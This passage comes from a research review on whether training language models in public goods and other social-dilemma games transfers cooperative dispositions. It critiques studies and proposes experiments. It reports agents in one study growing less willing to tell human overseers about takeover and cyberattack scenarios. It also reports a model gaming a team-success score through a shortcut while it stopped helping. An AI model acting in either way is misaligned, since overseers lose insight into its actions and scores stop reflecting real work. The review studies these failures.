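What transferred is less certain. A completed trade helps both sides, so an agent that cares only about its own survival should also want to trade. The success rate counts every encounter without a trade as a failure, whether one agent cheated or the two never agreed on a deal, so some of the improvement may come from better negotiating. The trained agents also dealt only with one another, so the comparison doesn't test how they would fare among exploiters.

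Another possible explanation is that the trained agents became worse at following instructions, which can happen when a model is fine-tuned on thousands of examples of one kind. The prompt told the agents to be exploiters. The unmodified agents roughly did that, while the trained agents largely ignored it. One could test this explanation by fine-tuning another copy of the model on Kimi-K2's reasoning about an unrelated subject and giving it the same prompt.

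Hsing and colleagues argue that the change in moral leaning shows a disposition that reshapes an agent's beliefs. Moral leaning is a score that agents adjusted themselves, by up to 0.1 after each encounter. The trained agents began at −0.8 and ended at about −0.75 on average, so their scores changed less over a whole lifetime than they could have after a single encounter. They cooperated but still rated themselves as nearly pure exploiters.

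*Alignment Propagation*, an earlier abstract on the same project by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reports that about 20% of the agents had to be seeds to shift a group that deliberated openly, and about 50% to shift one that negotiated in pairs. A speaker in a team reaches all four teammates at once, while a trader reaches one partner per encounter. But one seed in a team of five is 20%, so the Red-Black Game can't show whether a smaller share would be enough. The two environments also differ in many ways besides who hears each message.

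### Rewards that make contributing pay

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public goods game more literally, treating each language model's work on a shared task as its contribution. The models answer one after another. Each sees either the previous model's answer or all the earlier ones, and the last answer counts as the team's. A model that makes little effort saves computation and still benefits if the others do well.

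Their game is a threshold public goods game, in which the group must reach a certain level or the project fails. Write c for the score of a model's own answer, C for the score of the final answer, B for the threshold and n for the number of models. A model's reward is

−(cost of its answer) + (ρ/n) × C − (a penalty if C is below B) + γ × (c/B) × C

where ρ sets the value of the shared result and γ the strength of the last term. The first three terms are an ordinary threshold game, with ρ/n playing the part of the marginal return. The last term pays each model for its own contribution, and pays more when the team does well.

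For example, suppose the team has just reached the threshold, ρ/n and γ are both 0.5, and the effort of raising an answer's score by one point subtracts 1 from the model's reward. The last model's score is also the team's score. Without the final term, raising that score by one point adds 0.5 to the last model's reward, for a net loss of 0.5. The final term adds about 1 more, for a net gain of about 0.5.

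Liang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about costs and scores, every model makes an effort in the only equilibrium. They then trained models with this reward using PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Morri and colleagues used for small agents. The trained teams did better than single models and other ways of combining models on tests of programming, factual knowledge, mathematics and language. In some tasks, a model did better when it saw only the previous answer than when it saw all the earlier ones.

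These tests measure the quality of the joint answer. They are weak evidence about whether a model is disposed to cooperate, because the reward gives even a selfish model a reason to work hard. Liang and colleagues solve the dilemma by changing its payoffs, so a model that learns to work hard under those payoffs gets no practice in giving something up for the group.

### A reward shared by a whole organisation

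*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) went further and dropped individual rewards. The researchers trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, and they all share files and a message board. Across 147 training environments, every agent received the same credit for the organisation's total reward. A specialist that did nothing got as much credit as the one that solved the problem, and the researchers relied on large amounts of training to average out these errors in credit.

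This tests what a model learns when its reward is the collective welfare of a group. It isn't a public goods game, because no agent has a private payoff.

The training raised the organisations' average score from 46.3% to 51.8% across 16 benchmarks that it had not included. With eight specialists, the trained model beat a single copy of itself on 12 of the benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. But a single copy that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing more text, although the organisation finished in about a third of the time.

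As training went on, the agents also reasoned more about their colleagues and offered more help. The share of tasks in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

This helpfulness didn't make the models consistently more cooperative elsewhere. Zarov and colleagues also ran collective-action experiments, in which training did not uniformly improve cooperation, which varied with incentives and enforcement. A model can learn to work well with copies that share its reward and still respond to the payoffs when interests conflict.

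The safety tests offer the closest comparison with the harmful-action result in *Pedagogical Games*. They presented the organisation with a chance to take control from humans, a cyberattack, and a request to sign a doctored safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at every stage of training at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. Training therefore had almost no room to reduce harmful actions.

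However, agents became less likely to tell humans what was happening. Reporting declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the safety report scenario, it fell midway through training and later recovered. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern organisational insularity. They suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

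Counting harmful actions would not detect this change, because an agent that refuses to join an attack but says nothing about it has taken no harmful action. The result also shows that it matters whose payoffs the collective reward includes. In an ordinary public goods game, the players' choices affect only members of the group. The humans overseeing this organisation were outside the group, and the reward did not include their interests.

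### Paying to warn a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which an agent can give up reward to protect its partner. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe. It can either answer a simple question for a private reward or give up some reward to discover its partner's unsafe option and post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents' final choices are their best safe options.

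In one version, the partner followed a script, so the team succeeded if and only if the agent paid for the information. Paying cost the agent 0.45, a fee of 0.10 plus the 0.35 it could have earned from its own question. Team success was worth 1, and Malenfant varied how this was divided between the two agents. With a share of 0.40, the agent lost 0.05 by helping, while its partner gained 0.60. The agent's share works like the marginal return in a public goods game, and helping is a dilemma whenever that share is below 0.45.

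Before any special training, models behaved very differently in this dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly, as it did when the fee changed. When helping meant a private loss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still helped in 46.3% of decisions and its Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping the partner safe.

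Yet Fable 5 looked selfish when its partner was another agent instead of a script. It paid for the information only 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15, and never when it was 0.40. This may be because help was guaranteed to work with the scripted partner, whereas Fable 5's teams never succeeded in the full game, even when the information was free. Testing only one version of the game would have misrepresented how cooperative the model was, and so how much training could change it.

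Malenfant then tried several ways of improving play in the full game. The most revealing was GEPA, in which a model rewrites its own prompt after reviewing its past attempts and scores. This isn't fine-tuning, because the model's parameters don't change, but it shows what pressure to raise a score can produce. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

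The model had learned a shortcut. In the examples it learned from, the option that looked best was always the unsafe one, so agents could succeed by choosing the second best without asking anyone. Malenfant then kept the prompt fixed and changed which option was unsafe. Team success fell to 12.5% when an option's apparent value no longer indicated whether it was safe. It fell to zero when the option that looked worst was the unsafe one, because the right choice was now the option that looked best, which the model had learned to avoid.

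The model had stopped helping its partner, but it looked like a perfect cooperator when judged only by the team's score. The same could happen in training on any social dilemma, including a public goods game, if the examples contain a pattern that predicts the right answer.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses pairs of examples that look the same but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can succeed in both. It also replays each game with and without the paid-for information and gives credit for the difference the information made. Five models improved with CREDIT continued to pay for information wherever the unsafe option was, though only in this one game. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 then completed nearly every step from the query to the safe choice, while the three smaller open models often failed to act on the warnings.

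## Why might the two games teach different things?

If the gap that *Pedagogical Games* reports between group and pairwise training is real, it could have at least five causes. Group games may teach a model to consider everyone's interests. The rewards may have differed between the two games. Graded contributions may give a model more to learn from than a choice between two actions. The prisoner's dilemma may be so familiar to language models that training on it adds little. The group games may also have been the right difficulty for the models tested. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results if an experimenter changes one feature at a time.

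### Considering the whole group

In a group of four, a contribution helps the three other players equally, whatever each has done. A model rewarded for contributing might learn to consider how its actions affect everyone, including people it isn't dealing with directly. Harmful actions in other tasks often affect such people, so the habit could carry over. If this is right, training in groups of four should reduce harm more than training in pairs, even when the actions and the reward are the same.

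The main difficulty is that, with a total-payoff reward, a model can get full marks by always giving everything, without working out who benefits.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalise. The most salient feature of a public goods prompt may be the largest number the model can name, so training on the game might teach the model to favour large numbers. That preference would hardly reduce harmful actions in tasks that have nothing to do with tokens, so a real reduction would need a broader explanation.

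### The reward instead of the game

In the two-player public goods game from the first section, with an endowment of 10 and a multiplier of 1.5, the players' total payoff is 30 if both give, 25 if one gives and 20 if neither does. A player who gives therefore raises the total by 5, whether the partner also gives (from 25 to 30) or keeps everything (from 20 to 25).

In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs total 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2. In the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the total runs from 80 to 128, and each player who gives everything adds 12. In both games, an agent rewarded for the total does best in the current round by cooperating, whatever the others have done.

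In some prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating can lower the players' total payoff. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the total is 8 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 6 if both defect. If the partner is going to defect, defecting as well raises the total from 5 to 6. Cooperating always raises the total only if T + S is greater than 2P and less than 2R. Even then, an agent in a repeated game that cares about later rounds might withhold now to make a selfish partner give more in future.

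Apart from these cases, an agent needs to reciprocate only if its reward depends on what others did earlier, or if it maximises its own payoff over many rounds with partners who respond to its actions. Tennant and colleagues' combined reward meets the first condition because it penalises the model for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated.

The two games could teach different things because models are rewarded differently in them. Suppose a researcher rewards total payoff in public goods games and reciprocity in pairwise games. The first reward teaches a model to benefit others regardless of their behaviour. The second teaches it to respond to a partner's last move, but in an unrelated task a user or bystander may not have made a move. If the rewards explain the difference, a model trained on total payoff in pairs should transfer as well as one trained on it in groups, and a model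 trained on reciprocity in groups should transfer poorly.

Tennant and colleagues' four rewards produced clearly different behaviour in the same prisoner's dilemma, which is good evidence that the reward changes what a model learns from a single game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports something similar for group games such as Avalon, in which some players have hidden roles. The fine-tuned agents became good at inferring roles from the discussion and predicting what others would do. In separate tasks about steering votes and getting teams approved, agents learned to influence other players' decisions when the reward explicitly captured that influence. A selfish player could use these social skills just as well, but the results suggest that playing in a group doesn't by itself determine what a model learns.

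A study that used the same reward in both games and still found the gap would rule out this explanation. *Pedagogical Games* describes its rewards in a way that fits either a total-payoff rule or a reciprocity rule.

### More informative practice

Graded contributions could also help for a reason that has little to do with morality. In a common training method called GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that earned more than the others. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the calculation for any numerical reward:

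advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every answer earns the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare and sets all the advantages to zero. *DAPO* (2025) points out that the reward then has no effect on the model.

Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time and answers each prompt eight times. All eight answers will be "cooperate" for about 66% of prompts (0.95⁸), and the model learns nothing from those prompts. The table shows how quickly these ties become common as cooperation rises.

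| Chance of cooperating in each answer | Chance that all eight answers match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Answers tie less often when a model chooses an amount than when it chooses between two actions. A model that gives 18, 19 or 20 tokens with equal probability also contributes 95% of its endowment on average, but all eight of its answers to a prompt are the same only about once in 2,200 prompts. If it is rewarded for the total payoff, it keeps learning that 20 is better than 18.

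This example illustrates how the type of action could matter, but it doesn't describe the method of any study compared here. Tennant and colleagues, for instance, used PPO, which doesn't rely on comparing several answers to the same prompt.

Ties may even undo some learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model only on mathematics problems that it had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the updates. In a game where a model nearly always cooperates, the same penalty could pull it back towards its original behaviour.

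If the type of action causes the difference, training in pairs with graded actions should transfer as well as training in groups with graded actions, while training in groups with all-or-nothing choices should transfer badly.

There are several reasons to doubt that the effect is large:

- A graded game produces varied answers only if the model varies them. Suppose a model likes round numbers, giving 20 tokens 90% of the time and 10 otherwise. It also averages 95% of its endowment, but its answers all match for 43% of prompts.
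- Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences. If seven answers give 20 tokens and one gives 19, the odd one out has an advantage of −2.65. It would have exactly the same advantage if it had given nothing. Much of the extra signal near full cooperation is therefore about trivial amounts.
- Developers can discard ties. *DAPO* generates extra answers and drops the prompts where they are all right or all wrong, so ties cost computing time but don't leave the model with less to learn from.

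Untrained models' play can also vary little from run to run, even when actions are graded. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small and medium-sized open models through several games, usually 30 times each. Five of the eleven models with enough data showed virtually no variation between runs in the first round of a four-player public goods game with graded contributions, as did six of the twelve in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The two measures aren't strictly comparable.

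### A game the model already knows

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. They may already be able to reciprocate, in which case training them to do so would change little. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament like Axelrod's, against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of those strategies, and detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds.

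A model may also react to the wording of the game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Three larger models cooperated in every round when asked only for an action. The table shows what happened as the researchers removed the game's familiar features.

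| Version of the game | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with actions called Cooperate and Defect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same action names, but the game is unnamed and the payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Unnamed, with actions called Circle and Square | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six new dilemmas with random payoffs, Circle and Square | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

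The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" mattered far more than the name of the game or the exact payoffs. The researchers also examined the internal processing of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which handles a prompt in 32 successive layers. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the model leaned towards defecting for the first 24 layers, then swung sharply towards cooperating, and partly swung back in the last layer. The late swing disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square.

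Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that the size of that last correction tracks how much different models cooperate when they reason step by step. Their results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B leaned most towards cooperating in its last layer but almost always defected when it reasoned. The evidence from changing the action names doesn't depend on this claim.

These words can't explain a gap in results between experiments that avoid them, such as those in Tennant and colleagues and *Pedagogical Games*. Judging by the bottom rows of the table, models that see only neutral names have plenty of room to become more cooperative.

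A model can still learn to prefer an arbitrary label or position. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which the two actions were listed, without changing the payoffs, lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Training that rewards the action in a particular position could strengthen that preference, which wouldn't carry over to a task without that list. A model has less opportunity to use this shortcut when it chooses among graded amounts, because they have a natural order.

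If familiarity or labels explain the difference, training in pairs with two actions should transfer poorly, while training in pairs with graded actions, or in groups with either type of action, should transfer better. Randomly reassigning the labels in every training game should also improve transfer from pairs.

Familiarity doesn't obviously favour group games, though, because public goods games are famous too. Eight of the eleven models in Bin Tareaf's study made first-round contributions close to the human average of about half the endowment. That may reflect published results in the models' training data, although half is also an obvious number to choose. Training on pairwise dilemmas can also change a model a great deal, as the difference between Tennant and colleagues' selfish and moral copies shows.

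### The right level of difficulty

*Pedagogical Games* reports that transfer occurred only when the complexity of the environment matched the model's capability. This may be because a model learns little from tasks it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Developers of reasoning models already select training problems this way. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts how likely a model is to solve each problem and keeps those the model has an intermediate chance of solving. *ReNCE* (2026) got better results by training only on problems the model got wrong at least half the time, and permanently dropped any it answered correctly more than 80% of the time. If "correct" meant "cooperative", this rule would drop the prisoner's dilemma for the five models that always cooperated in Liu and colleagues' tests with two rounds of history.

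If difficulty is the cause, which game teaches more should depend on the model's ability. A weak model might gain more from pairwise dilemmas and a strong one more from public goods games. None of the other explanations predicts this. Testing it requires at least two models of clearly different ability.

The analogy with reasoning problems is loose, because a public goods game with more players is harder only if earning the reward depends on tracking what the others did.

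A model can also learn little from a task that often produces a useful signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts on which models improved slowly. On average, these prompts produced usable differences between eight answers 2.14 times per training run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 did so at least as often as the average learnable prompt, and the models still improved slowly on them. So even a well-matched game may not teach much.

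### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could train copies of the same model under all eight combinations of two or four players, all-or-nothing or graded contributions, and a reward for total payoff or for following a conditional rule. The conditional rule has to make sense in all the games. For example, a model could earn its own payoff minus a penalty of 1 for each token by which its contribution falls short of the others' average in the previous round. With a multiplier of 1.6, keeping a token gains the model 0.2 in a pair and 0.6 in a group of four, both less than the penalty. Contributing more than the average lowers the model's payoff without reducing the penalty. If only the current round counts, the best policy with graded contributions is therefore to match the others' average from the previous round.

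Under the same rule, if choices are all-or-nothing, a model in a pair should copy its partner. In a group of four, a model that keeps its 20 tokens gains 12, but the fine is 13.3 if two of the other three players gave everything and 6.7 if only one did. The model should therefore contribute when at least two of the others did.

The table shows which versions should reduce harmful actions most if each explanation is correct.

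| Explanation | Versions that should do best |
|---|---|
| Considering the group | Four players, with either type of action |
| Reward | Total payoff, in pairs and groups alike |
| Informative practice | Graded actions, in pairs and groups alike |
| Familiarity or labels | All except pairs with two actions |
| Difficulty | Different versions for weaker and stronger models |

Every copy should train for the same number of steps, with co-players drawn from the same population. The experimenters should keep tied answers in training and record how often they occur, because filtering them out could hide the advantage that graded actions are supposed to have. They would also need the untrained model and copies trained on their own payoff as baselines.

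Pairs and groups can't be matched on both what a player loses by giving a token and what that token adds to the total. With a fixed multiplier of 1.6, each token adds 0.6 to the total in both group sizes, but the player who gives it loses 0.2 in a pair and 0.6 in a group. If the experimenters instead fix the marginal return at 0.6, the player always loses 0.4, but the token adds only 0.2 to the total in a pair and 1.4 in a group. The fixed multiplier is the better choice for comparing total-payoff rewards. If pairs and groups differ, it would be worth repeating those versions with a fixed marginal return.

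### Why training runs matter more than test scenarios

Suppose again that training lowers harmful actions from 20% of test scenarios to 13%. An experiment with 80% power would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of scenarios needed for each of the two models is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.20 − 0.13)² ≈ 440

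where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The scenarios must be independent. Twenty stories reworded 22 times each would give far less information than 440 separate ones.

If group training lowers harm to 13% and pairwise training lowers it to 17%, comparing the two games directly would take more scenarios, about 1,250 for each game.

These calculations apply to particular trained models. A claim about a training method also has to account for the random seed, which controls chance events during training such as the order of the examples. Piche and colleagues trained eight copies the same way, and two of them became greedy.

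Suppose, for illustration, that harm rates among copies trained the same way have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The next table compares two training methods with true harm rates of 20% and 13%. To detect this 7-point difference with 80% power, the standard error of the difference has to be about 2.5 points or less.

| Models trained with each method | Scenarios per model | Standard error of the difference |
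|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 7.5 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 88 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 440 | 2.4 points |

With one model per method, the error is as large as the effect, and adding scenarios cannot fix this. Spreading the same 440 scenarios over five models nearly halves the error. About ten models per method are needed, or 20 in total.

Every model in the experiment with eight versions contributes to each comparison, so three seeds per version, or 24 models, are enough to detect a 7-point average difference between pairs and groups, between the two types of action, or between the two rewards. The familiarity explanation predicts that changing the type of action matters in pairs but not in groups. Detecting a 7-point difference between those two effects takes four times as many models, about 80.

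The agents trained in the experiment could all be copies of one original model. In Bin Tareaf's study, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% across twelve untrained models. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with other models before claiming that one kind of game works better for language models in general.

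## How can a disposition be told from a rule learned for one game?

A cooperative disposition and a rule learned for one game can produce the same choices in training. The table shows what would count as passing or failing a test at each of the four distances of transfer described in the first section.

| What changes | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or payoffs in the same game | The agent responds to what the actions do | It follows a label, a position or a number |
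| Co-players | It cooperates with unfamiliar cooperators and loses little to free-riders | It stops cooperating with strangers, or free-riders keep profiting from it |
| The game | It does what helps the group, even if that means taking less instead of giving more | It repeats the move that earned a reward in training |
| The kind of task | It does less harm and completes as much work | It does as much harm as before, or does less only because it does less of everything |

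### New labels and payoffs

Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when the prompt lists cooperation first and 10% of the time when it lists defection first. On average it cooperates half the time, but only because it has a 90% chance of picking whichever action is listed first. Testers therefore need to report the results for each order separately.

Rewording a game's instructions is not enough to tell a disposition from a rule learned for that game. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) reworded the prompts for six games and found no clear effect across 41 models. But reversing the order of the two actions made a large difference in Bin Tareaf's study.

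Changing the payoffs can reveal what the agent is aiming for. The next table shows what three kinds of player would do in the four-player public goods game if only the current round counted.

| Multiplier | Selfish player | Player who maximises the group's total | Player with a habit of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |
| 1.6 | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| 4.8 | Gives | Gives | Gives |

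In a four-player public goods game, a multiplier between 1 and 4 creates a social dilemma, but an agent that cares about the group's total and one that gives out of habit would both give. With a multiplier of 4.8, the giver gets back 1.2 for each token, so even a selfish agent would give. With a multiplier of 0.8, the giver loses 0.8 per token and the other three players gain only 0.6 between them, so an agent that cares about the total would keep its tokens while a habitual giver would not. Defective Coordination served the same purpose in Tennant and colleagues' tests, and their utilitarian model did badly in it.

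### Unfamiliar and hostile co-players

An agent that always gives everything loses tokens in a group with three free-riders. If each player starts with 20 tokens and the multiplier is 1.6, the agent's 20 tokens grow to 32, which are split equally so that each player gets 8. The agent ends with 8 tokens and the free-riders with 28 each. The agent has cooperated fully and raised the group's total from 80 to 92, but it is 12 tokens worse off than if it had given nothing, and the free-riders have no reason to change.

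The next table extends this to ten rounds. The matching player gives 20 tokens in the first round and, in each later round, the average of what the others gave in the round before.

| Policy | Group total with three copies of itself | Its own total with three free-riders | Each free-rider's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 1,280 | 80 | 280 |
| Matches the others | 1,280 | 188 | 208 |
| Never gives | 800 | 200 | 200 |

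The first two policies both cooperate in every round when tested with copies of the same agent, so that test can't be used to distinguish them. Their behavior differs with free-riders, each of which gains 80 tokens from the agent that always gives but only 8 from the one that matches.

Matching has a drawback too, since it can lower the group's total. If one free-rider joins three matching players, their contributions shrink by a third every round, and the free-rider ends with about 271 tokens and the group with about 906. If the other three always give, the free-rider ends with 440, but the group's total is 1,160. An agent can therefore become harder to exploit while its group becomes poorer, or the reverse. Testers should report both collective welfare and exploitability for groups of copies, groups of free-riders and mixed groups. A tougher test is to train a new agent to exploit the finished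 one, as Piche and colleagues did.

Cooperative co-players can also make an agent look more cooperative than it is. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played a ten-round public goods game in groups of ten with a multiplier of 3. Some groups included one or two programs that gave everything they had in every round. Without these programs, players typically began by giving about 55% of their tokens, and contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round in the baseline condition. Adding one program roughly stopped the decline, and adding two made contributions rise.

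Each model then played a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Having played with the generous programs made no significant difference to how much a model gave, except that GPT-4.1 gave more if its earlier group had included two of the programs and everyone had seen each player's contributions. With so many combinations of conditions, that one result could be chance. The amount given depended far more on which model was playing. Gemini gave generously, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

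Hu and colleagues conclude that the models adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm. The results fit that conclusion but provide little evidence about training. The experiment never changed the models' parameters, so only the short summary could carry anything over.

They also argue that the generous programs made the models' preferences more selfish, because the models gave less relative to what they expected from others. This doesn't follow, because anyone who matches only part of an increase in others' giving, as Hiraishi and colleagues' participants did on average, will seem more selfish by this measure when others become more generous, even if their disposition hasn't changed.

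### Other games and shared resources

A cooperative player gives more in a public goods game but takes less from a shared resource such as a fishery. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests language models on the second problem, known as the tragedy of the commons.

Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to 100. If each agent takes 10 a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 fish double to only 50, and the agents empty the lake the next month. To measure cooperation, a tester needs the total catch and how the agents divided it, as well as how long the fish last, because agents that never fished would keep the lake full but gain nothing from it.

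A test like this changes several things at once, including the need to plan ahead. One of Kumar and colleagues' games matches the public goods game more closely. Ten players share 100 tokens and can take up to 10 each, then the game triples whatever is left and divides it equally. A player who leaves a token gives up 1, and everyone gets 0.3. The payoffs are the same as in a public goods game with ten players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 3, but the most cooperative choice is the smallest number instead of the largest.

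Several small models seem not to have noticed such differences. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B behaved in much the same way in three games:

- In the shared-resource game, they took between 9.5 and 10 tokens each, close to the most selfish choice.
- In a game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort anyone makes, they chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 out of 10, which is close to the best choice for the group.
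- In a game where ten players had to raise 100 tokens over ten rounds, 1 token each per round was enough. They gave between 8.7 and 9.8.

These models would look like free-riders to a tester who saw only the first game and like ideal cooperators to one who saw only the second. A preference for large numbers explains all three results. Some larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, did adjust to the game, taking between 4.1 and 5.3 tokens in the first and giving between 1.0 and 2.1 a round in the third.

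### Scenarios written in language

Concordia is a platform where language models play characters in a story, and a game master decides what follows from their actions. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents. There were five settings:

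- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game.
- Friends choose which pub to meet in.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on new ones with unfamiliar co-players. Copies of the agent made up most of the group in some scenarios and a minority in others. An agent that cooperates only with copies of itself would do well in the first kind of scenario and badly in the second. The organisers also included a few groups that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to check whether agents would notice.

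The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so they may have tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios.

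Every team in the contest used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it. To compare training games, an experimenter would instead keep the code fixed and swap in a model trained on pairwise games, one trained on group games, and the original. The contest suits this comparison because its reality show scenario includes pairwise dilemmas and its strike scenario is a group dilemma.

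GT-HarmBench has many more scenarios, but each involves only one decision. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn suitable entries from a public list of about 1,600 AI risks into two-player games with two actions. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. GPT-5.1 also filtered the scenarios for realism and correct structure, leaving 1,535.

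Across 15 models, 39% of choices failed to maximise the two players' combined payoff. The table shows the percentage that did maximise it in three of the six games. In chicken, the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
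| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than Gemini 3 Flash in the prisoner's dilemma but much worse in the stag hunt, so a single score for cooperativeness would hide how the two models differ from game to game.

A model might score high on this benchmark without considering the payoffs, because the cooperative option is often the one that sounds more responsible, such as limiting weapons. The measure also counts only the two players' payoffs, although a military or commercial decision can affect many other people. Because every scenario has two players and two actions, a model trained on pairwise dilemmas would have an advantage. If a model trained on group games still did better, that would be strong evidence for group training.

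MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, tests for harmful actions more directly. Its 134 text-based games award points and record the harm players do. Its creators reported that agents trained to earn points behaved less morally than agents that chose actions at random.

That finding comes from only 30 of the games. The creators called these the test set, but chose them because trained agents behaved badly in them, doing more harm as they scored more points. Such games are useful for studying the conflict between scoring well and behaving ethically, but the result doesn't show that trained agents behave worse than random ones across all 134 games.

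The comparison between trained agents and language models is also unfair. The trained agents practised each game for 50,000 steps, or about 500 complete plays, and possibly 16 times as many, because the code appears to run 16 copies at once. The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene. Comparing one language model before and after fine-tuning would avoid this problem, but the tester would still need to use all the games, or choose a subset without looking at any harm scores. The tester should report points alongside harm.

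### Unwilling or unable?

A model may score low in a complicated environment because it can't do the task or because it is unwilling to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tries to separate the two. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the prompt told them all to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then had a program handle either the requests or the replies. If agents do poorly when requests are automated, this suggests that they don't send what others ask for. If they do poorly when replies are automated, it suggests that they don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished work.

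The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both scored poorly on their own, but for opposite reasons. Flash answered requests well but did the rest of the task badly, while o3 did its own tasks well when its requests were reliably answered.

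Yadav and colleagues interpret results like o3's as a failure to cooperate. The o3-mini result makes this less certain, because automating the model's requests cut its score from 50% to 17%. When o3-mini made its own requests, it answered about 95% of those it received, so it wasn't generally unwilling to help. A program that asks for everything every round may have sent more requests than the model could handle.

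If a model completes more joint work after training on a social dilemma such as a public goods game, automating half of the exchange could show whether it has become more helpful or just better at asking.

### Instructions to behave badly

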